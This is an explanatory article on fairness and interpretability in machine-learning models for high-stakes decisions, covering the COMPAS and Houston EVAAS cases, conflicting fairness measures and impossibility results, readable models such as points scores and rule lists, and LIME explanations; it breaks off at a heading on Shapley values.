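# Fairness and interpretability in machine learning for high-stakes decisions

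## Why is it a problem when an opaque model decides about people?

Researchers, courts and regulators want machine-learning models that help to decide about people to be fair and interpretable. A fair model, roughly, does not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. An interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a points score, is simple enough that a person can read how it reaches each output. Banks use models to choose borrowers, employers to screen applicants, courts to estimate who will offend again, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and welfare offices to pick claims for investigation. Many of these are black-box models, which people cannot follow from input to output because the process is too complex or somebody keeps it secret. Proposals for reform tend to include demands for both fairness and explanations, though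 it is not obvious that the two belong together.

### From past cases to a decision

A machine-learning model is built from past cases with known outcomes. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record held 46 features, such as age, temperature and blood results, and showed whether the patient had died. About 11 percent had. A training program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The researchers trained the model on 9,847 patients and held back the other 4,352 so they could test it on cases not used in training.

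In the type of model that Caruana and colleagues favour, each feature adds to or subtracts from a score *s*, and a standard formula converts the score into a probability of death, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). An average patient starts at about −2.2, which is a risk of roughly 10 percent. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point raises that patient's risk to about 23 percent. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, which alone would raise the average patient's risk to about 14 percent.

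Somebody still has to turn the model's score into a decision by choosing a cut-off above which the hospital admits the patient. That choice depends on how many needless admissions the hospital will accept to prevent a death, which cannot be determined from the data. In other settings, a judge or caseworker receives the score and is supposed to weigh it with everything else, but it can be very hard to establish how much weight they give it in practice.

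A decision is high-stakes when a mistake deprives a person of something important that is hard to restore, such as liberty, health, or a livelihood. The person usually cannot opt out. A defendant, for example, does not choose the court's risk tool. A flaw in a widely used model can also do more harm than an eccentric judge in one courtroom, because it recurs in every case that has the same features.

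### Kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'* separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency withholds a model's workings to protect a product or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical skill, because most people judged using a model have never learned to read code. The third is the model's complexity. A neural network passes its inputs through thousands or millions of numbers set during training. None of these numbers has to correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason, so even specialists with full access to the network cannot work out why it produced a given result.

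The remedy for opacity depends on its cause. Publishing a model ends secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a layperson's lack of skill, but neither helps with a network that its own makers cannot understand. Public debate often confuses these problems. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, is the standard example of a black box, but its workings are hidden because its maker, Northpointe, claims them as a trade secret. Outsiders cannot tell whether the formula is complicated. In her concurring opinion in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which just four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

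### What opacity prevents

The pneumonia records come from a mid-1990s project whose researchers had trained their own neural networks and had full access to them, but still could not say what the networks had learned. They did know that the networks were their most accurate models. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler method.

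The team was also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because it would have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

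The researchers inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that one fault, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not look for others. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared safe, but nobody could check. The team used logistic regression instead, where a researcher could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

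Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable additive model on one of the project's datasets. They found the asthma pattern again, along with two that the first team had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. They suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, but did not confirm it. Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. It scored 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, a much less readable method. The case is limited as evidence because nobody checked whether the neural network had learned the asthma rule. The rule also stood out only because any doctor knows that asthma is bad for the lungs, and reading a model exposes only the errors that the reader knows enough to recognise.

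Eric Loomis wanted to dispute a risk score used in his sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included three COMPAS risk scores, each on a scale of one to ten, and all three rated him high risk. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed sentences totaling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

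Loomis argued on appeal that the score violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because he could not check its accuracy without knowing how Northpointe weighed the factors behind it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered that he had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, such as his twelve prior arrests, and he could correct those answers or argue that other facts made the score wrong. In effect, the court held that access to the inputs and the score is enough, even when the calculation is secret.

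The court did bar judges from using COMPAS scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required them to name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report with a score must also carry written warnings, including that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that researchers in some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

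The secrecy may not have hurt Loomis himself, because the trial judge later said that he would have passed the same sentence without the score. The dispute over gender shows the problem more clearly. Loomis objected to any use of gender and believed that being male raised the score, while the state said that COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court ruled that using gender promoted accuracy, so it decided a question of fairness without establishing how COMPAS used gender. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS works and got few answers. They had also refused a brief from Northpointe, although she thought "the court needed all the help it could get."

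In Houston, nobody could answer for the scores used to rate teachers. From 2011 the city's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, divides the result by its margin of error, and sorts teachers into five bands. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued. According to the 2017 ruling in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, SAS withheld its code from both the teachers and the district, and the district never audited the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher but still could not reproduce them.

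Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one score alone, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Small errors mattered, because a teacher at −2.01 fell into a lower band than a teacher at −1.99. Like Wisconsin, the district said that the score was only one of several factors. The judge did not believe this, given the district's own targets for removing low scorers. He found that the teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

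Because the teachers could not check their scores, the judge let their claim to a fair procedure go forward. They lost their other claims on summary judgment. They had argued that EVAAS was systematically biased against large categories of teachers, depending on the type and size of their classes. Education Week (2017) identifies teachers of English-language learners and teachers of high-achieving students as groups at risk. The judge replied to the bias argument that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling also did not force SAS to publish anything. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm cannot meet the minimum of due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the algorithm secret.

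The parties settled that autumn. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, from the teachers' union AFT, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores.

### Doctors and judges are opaque too

Much of this would also count against human experts, who often cannot say how they reach a judgment. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, uses this point to defend opaque models. He argues that far less of medicine is explained than critics of black boxes suppose. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Where knowledge of causes is incomplete, explaining a result can matter less than producing it reliably and verifying that it is accurate. Requiring explanations could then deny patients a better tool in favour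 of a worse one that can be explained.

This is a strong argument for treatments, and it is probably right to require evidence of results. But good test results are not always enough to verify a model. The pneumonia network had the best test results available, and the asthma pattern would not have lowered them, because the asthmatics in the test records had also received intensive care. The test measured who dies under the care hospitals were already giving, so its results no longer apply once a model changes who gets that care. London could reply that the model should be verified in actual use, with a controlled trial. The 1990s team had a clinical trial in mind, but they held the network back because they did not want to discover its other faults by using it on patients.

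Nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either, but Wisconsin law treats a sentence imposed without explained reasoning as an error that a higher court may correct. Even if the judge's stated reasons are incomplete or are rationalisations, a lawyer can still check them against the record and appeal.

Evidence that a model is accurate on average also doesn't settle a person's complaint that her own result is wrong. One of the Houston teachers' experts conceded that there was good evidence that EVAAS scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. That evidence didn't help a teacher whose score came from a data-entry mistake. The judge treated whether the method measures teaching as a separate question from whether the vendor calculated a particular score correctly. This problem doesn't arise with a drug such as aspirin, because the patient has no decision to contest.

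London's case is strongest when a model advises a professional, someone can measure the outcome soon afterwards, and the person concerned wants the same thing as the institution. It weakens the more a decision resembles a penalty. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that a black box need not go wholly unexplained, since even an approximate account of it, produced afterwards by a separate method, can help clinicians use it well and justify their decisions.

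### Trust, accountability and the official lists

A person trusts a model when she is willing to rely on it. The model and the institution around it are trustworthy when they deserve that reliance. Users may trust a bad model because its explanations are clear, or distrust a sound one. Deepak P, Sanil V and Jose (2021), in *On Fairness and Interpretability*, suggest that understandable results raise users' trust in a way that fairness may not, at least in the short term, and that companies will therefore put interpretability first. Their position paper offers no data on this, but the incentive is plausible enough to keep in mind whenever "more trust" is presented as a benefit of explanation.

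The public-administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can question them, pass judgment and impose consequences. A model can separate the duty to justify a decision from the ability to explain it, as happened in Houston. The district had to justify a dismissal but could not explain the score, while SAS could have explained the score but had no such duty to the teachers. As a result, the teachers lacked contestability, the ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed.

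*Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, derives four principles from fundamental rights, including fairness and "explicability". It turns these into seven requirements, which include transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. The guidelines link fairness to explicability by treating fairness as partly procedural: people must be able to contest a decision and obtain redress, which requires an explicable process and an identifiable body accountable for the decision.

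The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the problem as one of risk management. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary framework requested by Congress, lists "explainable and interpretable" and "fair – with harmful bias managed" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST warns that the seven characteristics can conflict with each other and that addressing them one at a time will not make a system trustworthy.

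Researchers use much the same list. Vidal and Ferry (2026), for example, group interpretability and fairness with robustness and privacy in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK* that researchers had mostly studied them in isolation. There is good reason to expect tension between these properties because, as Deepak P and colleagues point out, people can judge an explanation one decision at a time, but judging fairness usually requires looking across many decisions or at the process behind them.

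One can argue that fairness and interpretability complement each other. If people can read a model, or get a faithful explanation of its outputs, they can see whether it relies on race or on a proxy for race, such as a postcode, and remove that reliance, much as the pneumonia researchers could correct the weight on asthma. Even when a model treats groups equally, each person should have a way to check her own case, which requires an explanation. On this view, a decision that is both fair and interpretable would deserve more trust than one with only one of these properties, and it would be easier to hold someone accountable for it.

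Spotting an unfair rule may be harder than the asthma example suggests, because a doctor could see at a glance that the asthma rule was wrong, while a proxy for race may not look wrong to anyone. Ferry and colleagues also collect results suggesting that interpretability does not always help fairness, including a proof that simplifying a model can reduce both its accuracy and its fairness, and experiments in which researchers produced fair-looking explanations for an unfair model.

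## When is a model fair, and why can it not be fair in every sense?

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) is the best-known challenge to how COMPAS treats minority offenders. The news organisation obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, where officials use them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. It matched the scores to later criminal records and counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new crime within two years. COMPAS labels scores from 1 to 4 as low risk, and ProPublica treated any higher score as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend.

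A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by what the model predicted and what then happened. ProPublica's counts cover 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

| | Black, rated low | Black, flagged | White, rated low | White, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Among Black defendants, COMPAS flagged 805 who did not reoffend (false positives, FP) and rated 532 who did reoffend as low risk (false negatives, FN). It correctly flagged 1,369 (true positives, TP) and correctly rated 990 as low risk (true negatives, TN). Most definitions of group fairness require some ratio from this table to be the same for both groups.

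| What should be equal | Formula | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged (demographic parity) | (TP + FP) / everyone | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (predictive parity) | TP / (TP + FP) | 63% | 59% |

Calibration extends predictive parity from a single cut-off to every score. Among people with score *s*, the share who reoffend should be the same for each group: P(reoffends | *s*, Black) = P(reoffends | *s*, white). If the score is a probability, a stricter version requires that share to equal *s*.

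A job applicant who thinks her group gets too few places is asking for demographic parity, which requires an employer to select the same proportion of applicants from each group. This is the easiest measure to check, but Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups differ in the outcome being predicted.

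The false positive rate matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended but whom a judge detained because of the score. The false negative rate matters to victims of the people COMPAS wrongly rated low risk, and to a Black reoffender who sees white reoffenders rated low risk more often. In lending, where the model predicts repayment, a false negative is an applicant who was denied a loan but would have repaid it. Hardt and his co-authors use "equal opportunity" to mean that this rate is the same across groups, and "equalized odds" to mean that both error rates are.

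Predictive parity and calibration address the complaint that a risk label exaggerates the danger posed by members of a particular group. ProPublica found that 47.5 percent of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men with that rating. A woman with a high score could therefore object that a judge who takes it at face value will overestimate her risk. This gap makes it plausible that using gender can promote accuracy, as the Wisconsin court held. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County wasn't using it.

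### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a medium or high score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion. The company argued that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a medium or high score predicted reoffending about as reliably for Black defendants as for white ones. ProPublica had reported the same thing, so the two sides disagreed mainly about which numbers measured fairness.

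Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the error rates remained far apart even when only scores above 7 counted as a prediction of reoffending, the cut-off some critics said should be used. Heavier criminal records do not fully account for the gap either. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were about 2.6 times higher for Black defendants, and still 1.72 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

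ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its two-year data file. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), this raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 percent, when it should have been 36.2 percent. The mistake distorts the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the measures conflict

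Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of *N* people, of whom a share *p*, the base rate, reoffend. The model correctly flags all the reoffenders except those it misses:

TP = *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR)

The PPV is the share of flags that are correct, so every correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing the false positives by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

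FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups. The last two factors then multiply to about 0.43. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the false positive rate is about 43 percent. In a group with a base rate of 0.4, the first factor is two-thirds, so the rate is about 29 percent. The rate is higher in the first group partly because a larger share of its members are correctly flagged, and with the same PPV, false flags rise in proportion to correct ones. Those false flags also fall on a smaller share of people who do not reoffend.

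In the Broward County data, the base rates of reoffending were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. With different base rates, only a tool that predicted perfectly could have had equal predictive values as well as equal false positive and false negative rates. The gap in false positive rates was still larger than it had to be, because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

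Equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would make the false negative rates diverge. Chouldechova calculates that the tool would have to miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders instead of 28 percent. She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up exact predictive parity by using different cut-offs for the two groups. Even a small difference in predictive value allows many more combinations of error rates.

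Which gap matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. If a flag added a year to a defendant's sentence and nothing else affected its length, then at the false positive rates in the table, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would get sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag instead gave defendants a place in a support programme, the same gap would favour the Black defendants.

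A more general result comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered scores instead of yes-or-no flags and set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated, in the strict sense, within each group.
- People who have the predicted trait get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the trait get the same average score in both groups.

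They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*. If *x* is the average score of people without the trait and *y* the average of those with it, then (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). If one group has a base rate of 0.5, its *x* equals 1 − *y*, and if the other has a base rate of 0.4, its *x* is two-thirds of 1 − *y*. Since *x* and *y* must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

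Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. The simplest score that meets them gives everyone the same number, which is useless for telling people apart. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing the algorithm with a panel of judges would not avoid the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come very close to meeting all three conditions only when it is close to one of the two exceptions.

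*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) shows how much unfairness remains in a score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. The weighted sum of the score's violations of the three conditions equals its mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread across the outcomes. In ProPublica's counts, Black defendants made up 66 percent of the reoffenders and 55 percent of the others, so that measure is about 0.12. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one condition to another, and Elzayn and Goldin found that many corrections largely do this on benchmark data. A more accurate score reduces the total. However, violations in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, so a small total can hide two large violations.

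*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that when base rates differ, no useful score other than a perfect one can satisfy any two of demographic parity at every cut-off, equal error rates at every cut-off, and calibration. Researchers working on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of such measures can certify a model as fair, because if the two groups' data differ in any way, someone can construct another comparison on which they come out unequal. This is a good reason to distrust a certificate based on four or five passed tests, but the theorem counts any difference between the groups as a possible failure, and few people would call all such differences unfair.

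Some papers try to drop the assumptions behind the theorems. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decisions made with it. Both are then possible under certain conditions, but Chouldechova's identity implies that the decisions will still have unequal predictive values. The 2026 paper instead lets people change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and shows that equal error rates and predictive parity can then hold together. Her identity implies that this can happen with imperfect predictions only if the base rates become equal. A base rate therefore isn't a fixed fact about a group, but this is little help to a court that has to score this year's defendants.

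Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, as Amsterdam's officials did when they built a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Asking the public may not produce one formula to use everywhere. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in insurance, hiring, sentencing and mortgages. Respondents would trade different things for fairness in different settings, and their idea of fairness included things missing from the formulas above, such as privacy and whether outsiders could manipulate the system.

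### Comparing individuals instead of groups

A model can have equal rates for two groups and still treat one person arbitrarily. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) proposed a standard of individual fairness, under which similar people get similar treatment. In its definition, *d*(*x*, *y*) measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 to 1, and *M*(*x*) is the model's probability of each outcome for person *x*. The model is fair if, for every pair of people, the distance between *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*) is no greater than *d*(*x*, *y*). If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, for example, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points.

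All of this requires the distance *d*. Dwork and her co-authors wanted it to be public and open to debate, and suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They acknowledged that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the most challenging parts of their framework. People may disagree, for example, about whether two applicants with the same income are similar if one had to overcome far more to earn it, and often for the same reasons that they disagree about whether a decision is fair. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) reduces the burden by asking for similar treatment of similar subpopulations, which requires only a small random sample of judgments about how far apart people are, though someone still has to make those judgments.

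In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a decision about a person counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Testing this requires a causal model, a set of equations describing which facts about a person influence which others. If the group is defined by race, for example, they use her record to estimate background factors that her race did not cause, change her race in the equations, and recalculate everything that depends on it.

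Suppose that prejudiced employers reject qualified people of one race, who then default on loans more often because they have no job. Changing a loan applicant's race in the model would also change her chance of having a job, and so her predicted risk of default. A lender that relies on employment would fail the test, even if its predictions were accurate. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence because they think a lender shouldn't base its decisions on the part of the default risk that race causes. They also think that once the lender stops doing so, the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity no longer matters.

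The weakness is that the data alone do not determine the causal model. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that gender affects many other features, so the female counterpart of a male applicant would probably have a different income. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that the definition implicitly assumes a person's other features stay the same. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the protected attribute did not cause, so the objection does not quite fit their proposal. It still matters, because two analysts who disagree about what race or gender causes can reach opposite verdicts on the same decision. The safest way to pass the test is to use only inputs that the attribute does not influence, but there may be very few such inputs for race.

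### Where to correct a model

Once an institution has chosen a fairness measure, it can intervene in the data, the training, or the output. Alves, Bernier and colleagues sort the main methods into these three groups in *Survey on Fairness Notions and Related Tensions*.

One way to change the training data is to reweight it. If a company hired few women in the past, the records of the women it did hire count for more in training, so that sex and hiring are no longer correlated. A more ambitious option is to transform the inputs until they carry no information about the group. Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, inputs that carry no group information, neither overall nor among people with the same outcome, cannot help to predict the outcome. It is possible to remove only some of the group information, but this reduces accuracy, and the loss grows with the difference in base rates.

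During training, engineers can penalise the model for unequal treatment as well as for wrong predictions. In adversarial learning, for example, they train a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output, and adjust the first until the guesses get worse. This requires access to the training process, which a school district or court lacks when it licenses a secret product.

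Correcting the output needs much less access. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model alone and set a separate cut-off for each group, using only scores, group membership and past outcomes. One cut-off per group is enough for equal opportunity. Equalized odds is harder because there may be no pair of cut-offs at which both error rates match. The method then has to choose at random between two cut-offs for some people. Decisions for the group that the model predicts well can be no more accurate than those for the group it predicts badly. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the institution a reason to collect better data on the second group. Until that happens, the method makes decisions worse for some people without improving predictions for anyone.

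Similar methods exist for other measures. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) describes a way to turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal predictive values, and shows that if the scores are off by at most three percentage points, the predictive values will differ by at most six points. All group-specific methods of this kind require each person's group at the time of the decision, and two people with the same score may get different results because they belong to different groups.

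### Why leaving out race is not enough

Fairness through unawareness, which means deleting race or sex from the inputs, fails when other inputs are proxies for them. A person's postcode, first language and shopping history may together identify their race almost as well as a box on a form, and a model will learn to use them if race helps to predict the recorded outcome.

Leaving race out can even create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to their driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. A model that uses only car colour will overcharge them. Adding race to a simple linear model lets it separate the part of the preference associated with race from the part associated with aggression, which removes the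 overcharge. Leaving race out also makes problems harder to find, because every group measure requires it.

### What the measures leave out

Every measure that compares predictions with outcomes assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. COMPAS is supposed to predict crime, but the records show arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures according to which police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without getting caught. Suppose that half of each group reoffends, and that police catch 80 percent of the offenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 percent. An analyst would then report an unavoidable conflict between fairness measures that exists only because police catch offenders in the two groups at different rates. Adjusting the model until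 its recorded error rates match would not fix this, because the errors would still be defined by records that reflect uneven policing. The same problem can occur in medicine, where one widely used algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how ill they were.

The group measures also describe results but not the reasons for them. Hardt and colleagues show this with two invented lenders. One scores applicants on their financial record, then raises or lowers the score according to race or a surrogate such as home language. The other scores them only on wealth, which differs between the races and directly determines who repays. Most people would judge these lenders very differently, but Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that race, repayment and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only those three variables must therefore produce the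 same result for both lenders. Even someone with the full set of inputs could not judge whether each lender is fair without deciding what the inputs mean and what causes what.

One response is to define fairness by the reasons for a decision. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, call a decision fair if it has at least one sufficient explanation that includes no protected attribute. Their example is a company that refuses a bonus to every woman, in a country where only women can take three months' parental leave. If a woman has taken the leave, we can't test whether changing only her sex would change the decision, because no man could have her record. The only explanation of the refusal is that she is a woman, so their definition correctly marks it as unfair. But a company that refused the bonus to anyone who had taken the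 leave would pass unless parental leave was also listed as a protected attribute, even though the rule could only hurt women.

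## What makes a model interpretable, and what do explanation methods compute?

Judging a decision by its reasons requires knowing what they were. An institution can make that possible by using an interpretable model, or it can keep a black box and run a separate program that produces post hoc explanations of the outputs.

### Models that people can read

Points-based scores are much older than machine learning. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) mentions one from 1928 that estimated who would violate parole. It added points if the prisoner was a "recent immigrant" or a "ne'er do well". Anyone could understand how the score worked, but that did not make it fair.

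Newer programs choose the points from data. One of them, RiskSLIM, searches for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that best fit past cases, with a penalty for every item it uses. Rudin shows a score it produced for whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. The score adds a point for each of these facts:

- The person was 18 to 24 years old at release.
- The person has a past arrest under a local ordinance.
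- The person has at least two prior arrests.
- The number of prior arrests passes a second, higher threshold.

It subtracts a point if the person was 40 or older. The total converts into a risk:

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, has two points and a risk of 73 percent. With the same record at 45, he would have no points and a risk of 27 percent.

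A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person decides the prediction. A program called CORELS produced this list from the Broward County data, to predict arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
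4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. A reader can see from the list that being male counts against people aged 18 to 20, even those with a clean record, and makes no difference to anyone else. The Wisconsin justices could not find out how COMPAS used gender.

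In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines the next one. The first question in a lender's tree might be whether an applicant missed a payment last year. If she did, the next question is about her savings, and if not, it is about her debts. Each path ends in approval or refusal. Most training programs choose one question at a time without looking ahead, which can make the tree larger and less accurate than necessary. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which searching for the best whole tree improved accuracy on new cases by a few percentage points.

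The pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to protect patients was mostly an additive model, which has one curve per input showing how many points each value adds to the score. The explainable boosting machine, a popular program for fitting additive models, builds each curve from many small single-input trees. A curve for age can rise slowly until 65 and steeply afterwards, while a points score can only approximate this with a few jumps. But separate curves can't represent an interaction between inputs, such as debt being harmless for people with high incomes and ruinous for everyone else. The engineer has to add a joint term for the two inputs, and every such term makes the model harder to read.

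Any of these forms becomes unreadable if it is large enough. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. She also describes a partial way around this limit. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having four bad credit accounts, or one bad account and a short credit history. Even if the list has hundreds of conditions, a refused applicant needs to see only one that she meets, because that condition alone was enough for the refusal.

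### LIME's local linear fit

Post hoc methods start from a model that nobody can read. To see what they calculate, it helps to apply them to a model small enough to check by hand. Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about each applicant and predicts these chances of repayment:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Good income** | 90% | 80% |
| **Low income** | 60% | 10% |

A quarter of applicants fall into each cell. The lender approves anyone with a chance of at least 50 percent, so it refuses an applicant with a low income and high debt, whose chance is 10 percent.

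LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, is a feature attribution method: it gives each input a number for its share in the output. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the applicant's record and change some of the inputs in each copy at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
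4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the results, so that it is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.

In symbols, the method minimises the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all copies *z*, where *f* is the black box, *g* is the linear model whose coefficients are the explanation, and π(*z*) is the weight.

The lender's model allows only four different records. If all four have equal weight, the best linear fit assigns −50 percentage points to low income and −30 to high debt. As more of the weight goes to the records most like the applicant's, these values approach −70 and −50, the effects of changing one fact while keeping the other fixed. The data do not determine how quickly the weights should shrink as records become less similar to the applicant's, so somebody has to decide. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations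 without Opening the Black Box*, found that local models of this kind can give widely varying estimates of an input's importance even when there is only one input.

Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can still expose serious faults. The team applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94 percent of held-out posts correctly. The explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99 percent of the posts containing "Posting" were in the atheism class.

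### Shapley values

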